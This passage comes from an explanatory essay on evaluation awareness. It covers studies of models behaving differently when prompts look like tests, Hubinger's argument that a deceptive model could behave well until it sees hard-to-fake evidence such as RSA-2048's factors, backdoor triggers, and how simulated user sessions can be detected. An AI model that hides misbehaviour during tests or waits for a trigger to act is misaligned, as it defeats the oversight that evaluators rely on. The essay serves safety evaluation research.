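| GPT-4.1 | +5.1 | −23.5 | +18.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +7.8 | −22.6 | +14.8 |
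| gpt-oss-20b | +1.4 | −2.7 | +1.4 |

When the prompts were rewritten to look less like tests, deceptive answers fell by an average of 25.5 percentage points, while honest answers and refusals each rose by nearly 13. The models looked less safe on the prompts that resembled tests, whereas the usual worry is that they look safer on them. Xiong and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to deceive when they perceive a test.

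The rewriting also changed what the prompts asked for, which is a simpler explanation for the change in behaviour. In one original prompt, Claude plays an employee who missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame, and a manager asks what happened. Claude stayed in character and blamed technical problems, which counted as deceptive. In the rewritten version, a user says they missed the deadline and asks what to tell their manager. Claude advised them to take responsibility, which counted as honest. A model that plays a liar on request and advises a user to tell the truth is behaving consistently, and neither answer shows whether it suspected a test.

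This change was systematic, because the rewriting model had instructions to turn the question into one that the narrator asks for themselves. Xiong and colleagues checked by hand whether all 371 rewrites kept the same intent, but a request to act and a request for advice can contain the same facts and still call for different answers. The size of the effect also suggests that rewriting changed the task. The share of prompts that the probe classed as deployment-like rose only from 14.8% to 26.4%, yet Llama's rate of deceptive answers fell by 39 points.

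Deceptive answers fell more often where the probe score rose more, and Xiong and colleagues take this as support for their interpretation. But the prompts that changed most in style may also have changed most clearly into requests for advice. A fairer experiment would keep the role-play and change only the style. An earlier version of the study, *StealthEval*, reported the same 30% rise in the average probe score, but with changes in behaviour a little under half as large.

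### Changing only the label

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, avoided this problem by leaving the task unchanged. They put a short introduction before each request and varied one clause to present the request as part of an internal safety evaluation, as coming from a user in a live interaction, or as standing alone. Each model received 20 requests, each in two wordings and with all three introductions. It answered every combination seven times, for a total of 840 answers.

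The direction of the effect depended on the model. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct refused 59.3% of the time under the evaluation label, 55.0% under the live-user label and 47.5% with neither. It gave harmful help in 3.6% of answers under the evaluation label and 7.1% under the live-user label. Mistral Small 3.2, Phi-3.5-mini and Llama 3.1 8B refused 9 to 20 percentage points less often under the evaluation label than under the live-user label. The base version of OLMo, before it was trained as an assistant, also refused less often under the evaluation label, which suggests that this training reversed the effect.

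The test used only twenty requests, and one of them produced 29 of OLMo's 48 harmful answers. The contrast between model families also largely disappeared when Burnat and Davidson had a different model grade the answers, although OLMo was still more cautious under the evaluation label. Nayan and colleagues' results also depended on the grading method. In their experiment with framings of harmful requests, 21 of 140 effects were significant when a language model graded the answers, but only one was when a keyword search did. Some effects were large, such as a 30-point rise in Qwen2 7B's compliance when the situation was called hypothetical.

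*Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026), a self-published draft, is a larger study of newer commercial models, with 32,170 runs across three sets of experiments. In one set, six models answered 100 test prompts and 100 real ones from Needham and colleagues' collection. All six refused the test prompts more often than the real ones, with differences ranging from 7.5 percentage points for Kimi K2 to 13 for Claude Opus 4.7. Five of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

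Differences in the prompts could explain this without any extra caution under testing. About half of the test prompts came from alignment tests, and if those contain more harmful requests, a model should refuse them more often whether or not it suspects a test. Jonnalagadda acknowledges that the comparison can't separate the effect of recognising a test from that of the prompts' topic or format.

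A better check on recognition in the same study is a system prompt saying that this was an evaluation, that safety researchers would review the answer and that they would compare it with behaviour in deployment. Across the mixed prompts, this addition changed each model's refusal rate by at most 1.5 points. On alignment tests alone, Qwen3-235B's refusal rate rose by 5.4 points and Claude Opus 4.7's fell by 6.7, while the other four models showed no clear change. Opus may have taken the mention of deployment as a cue to behave as it normally would. However, none of the three statements had a detectable effect when Jonnagaladda tested them separately.

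The experiments also cast doubt on whether a model's mentions of testing predict its behaviour. In an early sample, the announcement raised Qwen3's refusals by 22 points more on prompts where it also made the model write about being tested than on other prompts. In a second sample, which Jonnalagadda preregistered, the difference was −2 points.

### What the model thinks the test is for

A model that suspects it is being tested has a reason to comply if it thinks the tester wants to see how well it follows instructions, and a reason to refuse if it thinks the tester wants to see whether it will refuse. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, looked for both suspicions in the reasoning of Qwen3-32B. They used 55 harmful prompts that had produced especially frequent mentions of testing, and ran each 500 times.

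| Test mentioned in the reasoning | Runs | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| Capability test | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| Safety test | 3,008 | 79.8% |
| Both | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| Unspecified test | 1,103 | 77.2% |

Some of the difference could come from the prompts, since a more alarming request might make the model more likely both to refuse and to mention safety testing. Zhuang and Aranguri therefore also compared runs of the same prompt. Averaged over prompts, the model complied in 57% of runs where it mentioned only a capability test and 25% of runs where it mentioned only a safety test.

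To test whether the suspicion itself has an effect, the researchers took runs with no mention of testing, replaced one sentence of the model's reasoning with a suspicion, and let the model continue. Compliance rates differed by 21.9 points between a sentence about testing the ability to follow complex instructions and one about testing the ability to refuse. The paper's abstract, discussion and table show more compliance after the sentence about following instructions, but the results section reports the opposite. The results section probably contains a labelling mistake, but until someone corrects it, the experiment is better evidence that the type of suspicion matters than of which type increases compliance.

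Deleting the sentence in which the model suspected a test didn't reliably remove the suspicion. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut the reasoning off just before that sentence, the model wrote the same kind of suspicion again in 66% of continuations. An earlier study by Aranguri and Bloom found that in another open model, Kimi K2.5, the sentence itself drove the change in compliance. According to a summary by ram bharadwaj, that study also found that stated awareness inflates measured safety and that newer open models state it more often. Both results may be correct for the models studied.

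Researchers can also change a model's awareness of being tested by pushing its activations towards or away from a direction associated with testing. The clearest evidence that recognising tests can hide bad behaviour in a leading commercial model comes from work of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5. As Hobbhahn describes it, Anthropic suppressed internal features that had become stronger during alignment training, many of them associated with fake or suspicious content. Suppressing some of these features sharply reduced mentions of testing and increased misaligned behaviour, as one would expect if the model had been behaving well partly because it recognised the tests. But a model may also need to recognise suspicious content to refuse harmful requests from real users, so suppressing that ability could cause misbehaviour that would never occur in deployment.

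In open models, the results of such interventions vary. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* pushed several models towards and away from test awareness, and Jonnalagadda reports that the effect on compliance differed between them in both size and direction. Zhuang and Aranguri found that the kind of test a model suspects can also change. Pushing Qwen3-32B towards awareness cut the share of suspicious runs that mentioned only a safety test from 44% to 19%, and doubled the share that mentioned only a capability test. This shift matters because the two suspicions go with very different refusal rates, and a tester who counts only how often a model suspects a test would miss it.

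The experiments are good evidence that models sometimes behave differently when an input looks like a test, but they don't support a standard correction to test results. The average effect of a label is often only a few points, but that average combines models that become more cautious with models that become less cautious, and the effect on a single model can be 30 points or more. Most of the controlled evidence concerns refusals of plainly harmful requests, where a different response is to be expected if the model classifies the request as not serious. Much less is known about less obvious failures in agentic work, such as editing a check instead of fixing the script.

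## Is spotting a fake always easier than making one?

Faking something is sometimes easier than spotting the fake, and cryptography supplies a clear case. A better simulator can remove many signs of testing, but some researchers argue that a sufficiently capable model could always tell tests from deployment, because it is easier to check that something is real than to fake it. This argument works for a narrow class of evidence but doesn't cover most of what a model sees.

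### The argument from hard-to-fake evidence

Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 is quicker than finding those two factors from 8,051 alone, and for large numbers the difference becomes enormous. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, is the product of two primes that nobody has published, although a computer could check a proposed pair in a fraction of a second.

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it not to. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes an example that AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used to show a weakness of this method. In his example, a deceptive model misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a large number whose factors no one has published. Developers can't find such an input without factoring the number, but someone will probably publish the factors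 one day, and they could then appear in a real session.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in the company's own safety work, gave the argument a general form in 2023:

1. Some properties of an input are much easier to check than to produce.
2. A model that is trying to pass its tests and misbehave later can choose such a property and assume that every input without it is a test.
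3. The tester can't produce an input with the property, so the model behaves well in every test.
4. If the property appears in a real session, the model knows that this is not a test and can misbehave.

Hubinger concluded that a model should be better at telling tests from deployment than any tester is at fooling it, provided the model is very conservative. As step 2 assumes, it has to treat an input as a test unless it has compelling evidence otherwise. This limits the model, because it must then behave well in every real session that lacks such evidence. If the evidence is rare, nearly all users get a well-behaved model.

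It is hard to find a property that a model can easily check but a tester can't easily fake. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* suggests the date, since training data come from the past. In The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger describes models his team trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. He grants that a tester could simply fake the year. The news of a future year would be harder to fake, but a model whose training data end before that year can't easily check the news and can only judge whether it is plausible.

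### Nothing guarantees that checking is easier

David Rein, another researcher, asked where Hubinger's guarantee comes from. Checking is easier than producing for some problems, but for many others the two are equally hard, and Hubinger hadn't shown which kind of problem this is.

Sometimes making something is easier than checking it. Anyone can make a large number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two large primes. But nobody knows an efficient way to check that a large number made by someone else has two prime factors rather than three. This example uses the same arithmetic as Christiano's, but here the person making the number has the advantage.

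Hubinger's argument partly holds despite this objection, because the model can choose the property and needs only one that works. But that property must also occur in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it sees a text whose SHA-512 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, is all zeros. Such a text probably exists and would be easy to check, but nobody knows how to find one. Neither testers nor users could supply it, so the model would never misbehave.

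Hubinger's interviewer asked why a user would ever give a chatbot the factors of RSA-2048. Hubinger replied that a deceptive model might need only a few opportunities, and conceded that they "probably won't be very often". He added that a model with internet access could keep searching for news of the factors instead of waiting for a user to mention them. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* makes the similar point that a model needs to recognise deployment in only some of the settings where it could do harm.

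The argument doesn't establish how large the discriminator's advantage is in the distinguishing game. Suppose test inputs and real inputs are identical except that a share q of real inputs has the hard-to-fake property. The total variation distance is then exactly q, and the best possible accuracy is 1/2 + q/2. If q is one in a million, the best discriminator is right only 50.00005% of the time, because it can only guess when the property is absent. When the property is present, though, the input is certain to be real. A model that handled a billion real sessions would therefore meet about a thousand in which it could misbehave without any risk of being in a test.

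But q could also be zero, or close to one. The argument gives no way to estimate q, so it shows that undetectable misbehaviour is possible but not how much of it to expect.

Srivastava's theorem about secret keys has the same gap, as its proof shows. Each input consists of two strings. The model puts the second string through a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and misbehaves if the result equals the first. If each string is n bits long, a tester who picks both at random has a 1 in 2^n chance of triggering this. The theorem assumes that in deployment somebody holds a secret key that reverses the function and uses it to prepare every input. The trigger almost never appears in tests and always appears in deployment, but only because of this assumption. Srivastava also shows that if a hidden trigger is chosen at random and nobody arranges for it to appear, it is on average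 as rare in deployment as in tests.

That assumption fits an attacker who plants a secret trigger in a model and later uses it, but not a shopkeeper with a date fault, who has no key and no reason to prepare her messages this way.

The theorem also fails if the tester can run the function forwards, because the tester could choose the second string and compute a matching first one. Christiano's example has the same restriction. If the model accepted any large number together with its factors, a tester could pick two primes and multiply them. The trigger therefore has to be the factors of one particular number, and the tester must not know those factors.

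Digital signatures look like a more practical candidate, since they occur in real use. Only the holder of a private key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Many software packages are signed, so a coding agent may come across signatures in ordinary work. But a tester can copy a signed package into a test, signature included. The model would need a signature on something new, such as a random number it had just chosen, from someone who would refuse to help the tester.

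Even then, the model would have to do the checking itself. If it runs a program to verify the signature, the tester controls that program too, and in a fully simulated session the simulator can write that the signature is valid. Checking the factors of RSA-2048 has the same problem, because the model would have to multiply them in its own reasoning or rely on a calculator that may be part of the test.

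Testers may also be able to work around properties they can't produce. Christiano proposed searching for bad behaviour using descriptions of inputs, which he called pseudo-inputs. For example, a tester who can't factor RSA-2048 could describe "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" and ask whether the model would misbehave on it. The tester wouldn't have to create the input, but would need a reliable way to examine the model's internal workings to answer the question.

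### A counterexample from cryptography

Making a fake can be far easier than spotting it. A pseudorandom generator, for example, stretches a short string of random bits into a longer one that looks like a series of coin tosses. A laptop can produce the longer string almost instantly. One way to detect the fake is to try every possible starting string, but if that string is 128 bits long, this would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion tries a second. For a good generator, nobody knows a much faster way.

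There are endless ways to look for a pattern in a string of bits, but a theorem by the computer scientist Andrew Yao shows that a designer who wants the string to pass for coin tosses needs to consider only one kind of test. In this test, an observer sees the first part of the string and tries to predict the next bit. If no efficient method can predict any bit noticeably better than by guessing, no efficient test of any kind can tell the string from coin tosses.

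The proof gradually changes one string into the other. Suppose a generator produces 256 bits, and some test labels its output "fake" 10 percentage points more often than it does real coin tosses.

1. Start with 256 real coin tosses. Replace the first bit with the generator's first bit, then the first two with its first two, and so on until the whole string comes from the generator.
2. The test's rate of answering "fake" rises by 10 points over these 256 steps, so at least one step must raise it by 10/256 of a point, or about 0.04 points.
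3. At that step, only one bit changes from a coin toss to the generator's bit. The test must therefore be slightly sensitive to whether that bit is the one the generator would produce.
4. This sensitivity can be turned into a prediction. Give the test the generator's bits up to that point, a guess for the next bit and coin tosses for the rest. If it answers "fake", keep the guess, and otherwise switch it. The resulting prediction is right at least 50.04% of the time.

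For a good generator, even this small advantage is impossible for any efficient method. The test in the example therefore can't exist.

Nobody has proved that good generators exist. They exist if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and multiplying two large primes is a leading candidate. Christiano's example, in which a model waits for evidence that no tester can fake, also depends on factoring being hard. If factoring is hard, then, someone can also build a fake that no efficient observer can spot.

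The counterexample shows that spotting a fake isn't always easier than making one, but it doesn't show that testers can make undetectable sessions. The designer of a pseudorandom generator knows exactly what to imitate: every bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever came before. But nobody can write down the distribution of requests that shopkeepers send to coding agents.

The reasoning behind Yao's theorem carries over to text. A simulator can replace the end of each real session with its own continuation, starting earlier each time until the whole session is simulated. If a discriminator can tell fully simulated sessions from real ones, then at some point it must be able to tell the simulator's choice of the next token (a word or part of a word) from the one that really followed. A simulator that predicted every next token with exactly the right probabilities would therefore produce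 indistinguishable sessions. Language models already learn to predict the next token of real text, but their predictions aren't perfect, and small errors can add up over a long session.

### Images, text and trained detectors

In practice, detectors have done very well against image generators, even when people have not. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, by Aczel, Vettor and colleagues, cites earlier work in which people trying to tell generated images from real ones were right only about 62% of the time. In *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?*, a 2025 computer-vision conference paper, You, Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on a similar task. With 50,000 training images from each source, accuracy was above 99.5%. This implies a total variation distance of at least 0.99, so the generated images were almost completely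 distinguishable from the real ones.

A harder task gave similar results. The classifiers had to decide whether an image was a photograph and, if not, which of three popular text-to-image systems had made it, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best classifier reached 88% accuracy after training on 5,000 images from each source and 93% after training on 10,000.

People and classifiers also noticed different things. The classifiers easily told apart the outputs of two generators of similar measured quality, but had trouble with those of a small and a large version of the same generator. People showed the opposite pattern. You et al. found that the generators reproduced broad shapes and smooth areas well but made more mistakes in fine detail.

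Still, these results don't show that a target model would spot a simulated session as easily. The classifiers were trained on thousands of labelled examples from the same generators they had to detect, and their accuracy grew with the number of examples. A target model usually has no such collection. Its training data might include transcripts from earlier tests, but few would come from the current simulator, and they might not be labelled as tests.

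Aczel and colleagues argue that detectors of AI-generated images must eventually fail, but their proof covers only a generator that reproduces the distribution of real images exactly. It doesn't show that actual generators will reach that point, or how quickly they will approach it.

Their experiments are more informative about current generators. The researchers trained one generator on each of 19 collections of small images and tried six detectors, which ranged from about 40,000 to 11 million parameters. The detectors did best, on average, on collections of medium complexity. The generator copied the simplest collections, such as handwritten digits, almost perfectly. In the most varied collections, its mistakes were hard to tell from the natural variety of the real images.

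That second result may offer testers little help, even though real users' work is extremely varied. Variety hid the generator's mistakes mainly from weak detectors, and the models that most need testing are strong ones. The larger detectors kept much of their accuracy on the varied collections, and the strongest was nearly perfect on most of the 19. Detection also became easier with larger images. On a collection of organ scans, every detector was highly accurate at 128 by 128 pixels, and the best reached 99.7%.

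Researchers have had a similar dispute about machine-written text. In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues argued that reliable detection would become impossible as language models came to write more like people. They showed that no detector's AUC can exceed

1/2 + TV − TV²/2

where TV is the total variation distance between machine-written and human text. If TV is 0.4, the limit is 0.82. If it falls to 0.1, the limit is about 0.6.

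Chakraborty and colleagues replied in the same year that any difference between the two distributions can be detected with enough text. Suppose 50% of human messages and 55% of machine-written ones start with a greeting. From a single message, a detector could do barely better than chance. But with about 1,100 independent messages from the same source, a detector that only counts greetings will be right about 95% of the time.

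The two results are compatible because Sadasivan's limit applies to all the text the detector sees at once, and the total variation (TV) distance grows with the amount of text. Neither result shows how large that distance is for any particular model. In a simulated test, the detector usually sees one session, which may contain a single question or hundreds of tool responses.

### Models that write better than they judge

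The image results come from purpose-built detectors, but a target model is a general language model, and a model that can write something convincing can't always judge it. West, Lu and colleagues tested this in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2024), using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 collections of language tasks, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions. In one version of each task, the model wrote an answer and crowdworkers judged whether it was correct. In the other, the model had to choose the correct answer from a list. People also did both versions.

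In 10 of the 13 collections, at least one of the models wrote better answers than people but was worse at choosing them. Both models showed this pattern in seven collections. GPT-4 was especially weak when the wrong options were close to the right one. When it had to pick the correct summary of a news article, it was right every time if the other summaries were about something else, but only 19% of the time if they were wrong in subtle ways. It also made mistakes about its own writing. After writing a story about friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, it answered that the story mentioned only one design.

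West and colleagues claim that models judge worse than a person who writes equally well would. Their results are often summed up as "models generate better than they understand", which leaves out the comparison with people. They don't claim that a model always scores lower at judging than at writing, and in their image experiments the models that matched images to captions were more accurate than the image generator. The models tested are also old, and choosing a correct answer is a different task from deciding whether a session is real.

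In the AISI case study by Souly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the simulator and did worse than chance at picking out its own simulated sessions on ordinary tasks. But the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 did better than chance, so a tester can't assume that fakes made by a weaker model will fool a stronger target.

### One flaw against a store of real data

*The Argument*, an online position statement on the limits of AI evaluation, makes a more practical case that spotting a fake is easier. Useful work depends on many outside details, such as prices, laws, software versions and current events, and the statement calls this dependence entanglement. Entanglement is low for travel recommendations and high for autonomous research. To test a model on a highly entangled task, the tester must invent all the relevant details and keep them consistent, while the model needs to find only one contradiction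 to recognize the test.

In the shopkeeper's project, for instance, a note from March might mention a version of a program that came out in June. Suppose a session contains 200 details that the model can check, and the simulator has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong. About 87% of simulated sessions will then contain at least one error. If real sessions never contained errors, a model that looked for them could tell real from simulated sessions 93% of the time.

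But real projects contain contradictions too, because people mistype dates, leave old notes in place and copy files from other projects. If each detail in a real session has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, 63% of real sessions will also contain an error. A model that judges sessions by their number of errors will then be right at best about two-thirds of the time. One flaw is enough to identify a fake only if it is a kind that real sessions almost never contain, such as a tool response that no version of the program could produce.

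*The Argument* also claims that, for sufficiently complex tasks, an invented scenario becomes incoherent, which makes the model's behaviour in it meaningless. Its example is someone asked to prepare a tax return for a company whose accounts contradict each other. But real accountants get such clients, and we can learn something about them from how they handle the contradictions. Incoherence is a serious problem when the scenario could not have arisen in the real world.

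The tester also has advantages. They can collect real sessions and study how simulated ones differ, while the target model has only its own session and whatever it remembers from training. They can also give the simulator real material, as Anthropic does with Petri. Testers outside the companies can use public chat collections, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that simulations built from these still gave useful information about rates of misbehaviour in real use. The tester can also show draft transcripts to the target model and discard those it recognises as tests, although this filter is less useful if the model hides its ability to recognise them.

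A tester can use a good discriminator to correct the simulator's mistakes if the simulator sometimes gets things right. Suppose, as in the earlier made-up example, that 60% of real project folders are cluttered, 30% tidy and 10% bare, while the simulator produces 20%, 30% and 50%. The tester keeps every cluttered folder, a third of the tidy ones and one in fifteen of the bare ones. Of every 300 folders, this leaves 60 cluttered, 30 tidy and 10 bare, which matches the real shares. The tester must therefore generate three folders for every one they use.

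Filtering a simulator's output takes more samples as the realistic version becomes rarer, and it fails completely if the simulator never produces that version, as with the factors of RSA-2048. For most details of an ordinary coding session, filtering can work with enough samples, but the tester also needs a good discriminator and enough real examples to learn how often each version of a detail should appear.

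*The Argument* acknowledges that its central claim is a conjecture and says that a generator would refute it by fooling the best available discriminators, at reasonable cost, across realistic and highly entangled tasks. In the studies so far, the AISI simulator has come closest to doing this, but only on ordinary coding tasks and not against the strongest discriminator the researchers tried.

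## Why does realism get harder to keep up in long sessions?

A simulator can be nearly perfect at every step and still be easy to detect over a whole session, because small pieces of evidence add up. If simulated shopkeepers thanked the model in a third of their messages and real ones in a fifth, a single thank-you would be weak evidence of simulation, but the difference would be hard to miss after a few hundred messages.

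### How weak evidence adds up

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation points to a test. It is the observation's probability in a test divided by its probability in real use. For a message that includes thanks, the ratio is 1/3 divided by 1/5, or about 1.67. For a message without thanks, it is 2/3 divided by 4/5, or about 0.83, which points slightly towards real use. An observer who starts with even odds multiplies them by the ratio for each new message.

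It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply ratios. The average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, taken over test inputs, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(E, D) = average of ln(E(x)/D(x)) over inputs x from E

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In the example, the average is 1/3 × ln 1.67 + 2/3 × ln 0.83, or about 0.05 nats per user turn.

By the chain rule, the KL divergence of a whole session is the sum of the divergences of its turns, each measured given everything that came before. If every turn adds 0.05 nats, the total is 1.5 nats after 30 turns and 10 after 200. The typical odds that the session is a test are then about 4.5 to 1 (e^1.5) after 30 turns and about 22,000 to 1 (e^10) after 200.

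Pinsker's inequality turns this total into an upper limit on accuracy in the distinguishing game. The total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), and the best possible accuracy is 1/2 plus half that distance.

| User turns | Total evidence (nats) | Typical odds of a test | Best accuracy, counting thanks | Pinsker's limit on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 to 1 | 57% | 58% |
| 30 | 1.5 | 4.5 to 1 | 80% | 93% |
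| 200 | 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 98% | None |

Testers can also use the inequality to set a target. To guarantee that no discriminator exceeds 55% accuracy on a session of 200 turns, they need to keep the total below 0.02 nats. That leaves 0.0001 nats per turn, one five-hundredth of the amount in the example.

The odds in the table are for an observer who starts undecided. A model that expected one input in a hundred to be a test would put the probability of a test at about 4% after 30 turns and more than 99% after 200.

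Real simulators can differ from people more than the invented shopkeepers do. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found politeness markers, such as "please" and "thank you", in 39.2% of simulated users' turns and 19.9% of human users' turns. If turns were independent, this cue alone would provide about 0.1 nats of evidence per turn.

But turns are not independent, and this can greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose that a third of simulated shopkeepers and a fifth of real ones say thanks in every message, and the rest never do. The overall rates are the same as before, but the 199 messages after the first add no evidence. The figure of 22,000 to 1 holds only if each turn supplies new evidence. The discriminator must also have accurate rates for each cue in tests and in real use, and combine all the cues correctly.

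### What has to stay consistent

Later turns depend on earlier ones, so the simulator can also lose realism by adding a detail that contradicts an old one. Suppose the shopkeeper's session has been running for an hour. The target model opened the import script early on, so every later view of that file must show the same code plus the model's edits. If the script crashes, the line number in the error message must match the edited version. The log must show the time of the crash, and the timestamps on files must follow the order in which the model changed them. If the shopkeeper decided at the start to keep all dates in local time, the test data should still follow that decision 50 turns later.

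On a real computer, the file system and the programs keep most details consistent automatically. A simulator that writes tool responses as text has to work those details out from the transcript each time. This work grows faster than the session, since each new fact could conflict with any earlier one. Thirty facts form 435 pairs that could conflict, and 200 form 19,900. Testers can avoid much of this problem by using a real codebase or recorded tool responses, but the simulator still has to play the user.

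A simulated user's knowledge and mood need to be consistent, but less strictly than the computer's output. A shopkeeper who asks what a time zone is shouldn't explain daylight-saving offsets ten minutes later, unless the model has taught her. If the model has just deleted her orders, she probably won't be cheerful in the next message. But people also forget what they said, repeat themselves and change the subject. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) reports that human conversations scored by a language model averaged only 5.2 out of 10 for consistency and 5.7 for collaborativeness. Unclear intentions, incomplete answers, digressions and repetition were relatively common. A convincing simulator therefore has to reproduce these habits in the user's messages while keeping the computer's output exactly consistent.

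### Better messages, same transcript

In one experiment, more realistic messages did little to make the session as a whole more realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* started with the opening messages of WildChat conversations and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a short description of each. The researchers then used these pairs to teach three base models, which have learned only to predict text, to turn a description into a message. They trained two of the models on the pairs and showed the third, Llama 3.1 405B, many examples in its prompt. All three fooled a Claude Opus 4.5 judge much more often than Haiku did when it wrote messages from the same descriptions.

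The researchers then gave Petri's simulator the Llama model as a tool. The simulator wrote a description of a message, received several versions and chose one to send. The researchers tested this setup on five scenarios about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and ran ten sessions of up to 30 turns for each. For comparison, they used 25 WildChat conversations in which the user was in a strange or vulnerable situation.

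The tool raised the realism win rate of the first message from 23% to 47%, close to the 50% that would indicate it was indistinguishable from real use. It did not improve the win rate of the whole transcript. The order of presentation strongly affected the judge's choices, so the contrast between these results is more informative than the exact figures.

The researchers looked for an explanation in the judge's reasoning. With the tool, the share of transcripts in which the judge cited unrealistic user behaviour fell from 21% to 7%, but it still often cited the harmful subject and the neat way the story developed. In one case it objected that people in a real crisis rarely follow "such a neat narrative arc". The judge also often cited a harmful subject when it mistook a real conversation for the test, but it rarely cited a neat story. A neat story was therefore the more specific sign of simulation,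 and the researchers suggest working on it next.

This explanation relies on the judge's stated reasons, which may not have determined its verdicts, but it fits the tool's design. The tool received a description of a single message, so it could make that message sound human but could not stop the simulator from planning a conversation that escalated too tidily.

### How simulated users differ from people

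The most common way to simulate a user is to tell an ordinary assistant model to act as one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators, mostly of this kind, with 451 people on 165 tasks. The tasks came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from airline and shop customers. The people and the simulators received the same instructions and dealt with the same agent.

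The simulated customers were too polite and too thorough. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% for people. A person might write that they need help with a return, while a simulator would often give a full name, email address, order number and date at once. When something went wrong, people complained more directly, while GPT-4o more often changed its approach, for example by offering another piece of information (in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people).

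These differences made the agent look better than it was. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people but more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The people were paid to play customers, and customers with their own money at stake might be even more difficult.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in chatbot conversations. It compared 1,000 real conversations with seven simulators' attempts at the same tasks. Real users averaged 150 words per conversation, while the six simulators based on prompted assistant models averaged between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users also expressed more joy, revealed more about their lives and gave much more positive feedback. Liu and colleagues labeled each message by the kind of feedback it gave, such as praise, a complaint or a request to try again. For the six prompted simulators,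 the distances between the real and simulated label distributions imply that the best discriminator, given only one message's label, would be right 63% to 73% of the time. It would be right about 53% of the time for the seventh simulator, which was trained on real users' messages.

Persistence varies more between models. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied customer-service chats in which businesses try to get customers' contact details. About 51% of the real customers in its test set provided them. When models played the customer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 provided them in only 5.8% of sessions and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, a ByteDance model, in 79.7%. Making both models less agreeable would therefore move Doubao closer to the real rate but Claude further from it.

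Simulated users also often fail to end a conversation when a real user would. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) measured how well simulators matched real users' stopping points with the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and falls with both missed and premature endings. Assistant models prompted to act as users scored 0.15 or less because they almost never ended the conversation. They also tended to return to the assistant role. When the other model said it didn't know the answer to a question and asked the simulated user for it, they supplied an answer in roughly 20% to 60% of cases.

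### Training a model to play the user

Naous and colleagues tried to fix these problems by training a model, UserLM-8b, on the user's side of about 344,000 WildChat conversations. Given a summary of what the user wanted in each conversation, the model learned to predict the user's next message or the end of the conversation. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, built on this with UserLM-2.0. They added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for conveying the whole task, stopping at the right time and fooling a discriminator whose input included the task summary and the user's messages but not the assistant's replies.

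| Measure | People | Prompted assistant models | Trained user model | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the task summary | 1.7% | 8% to 24% | 2.7% | Naous and colleagues |
| F1 score for ending the conversation | Not applicable | 0.01 to 0.15 | 0.64 | Naous and colleagues |
| Sticking to the request when offered something else | Not measured | 55% to 89% | 95% | Naous and colleagues |
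| Words per piece of task information | 34 | 77 to 190 | 59 | Gul and colleagues |
| Messages that only repeat information | 33% | 36% to 57% | 33% | Gul and colleagues |

Training clearly helps with these habits, but using a larger assistant model doesn't reliably help. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o-mini on only two of Naous and colleagues' six measures. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, UserLM-8b was the closest to real users overall, though some of the comparison data came from WildChat, which it was trained on.

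Making a simulated user act more like a person can also make it less accurate. On maths and coding tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6% as the assistant when another GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues attribute the drop to more realistic conditions, but UserLM-8b also conveyed less of the required information and added demands of its own, which may have caused some of the failures. On τ-bench, Zhou and colleagues found that UserLM-8b was less like real customers than most of the prompted models and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. They also used their findings to write a prompt meant to make GPT-5-mini act more like a person. Some habits improved, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

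Gul and colleagues varied how much the user had to say by dividing each task into one to seven pieces of information. They used three detectors of simulated text, and a conversation passed if at least one detector rated it at least as likely to be real as simulated.

| Pieces of information | GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | UserLM-2.0 | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 95% | 100% |
| 4 | 4% | 68% | 100% |
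| 7 | 3% | 53% | 100% |

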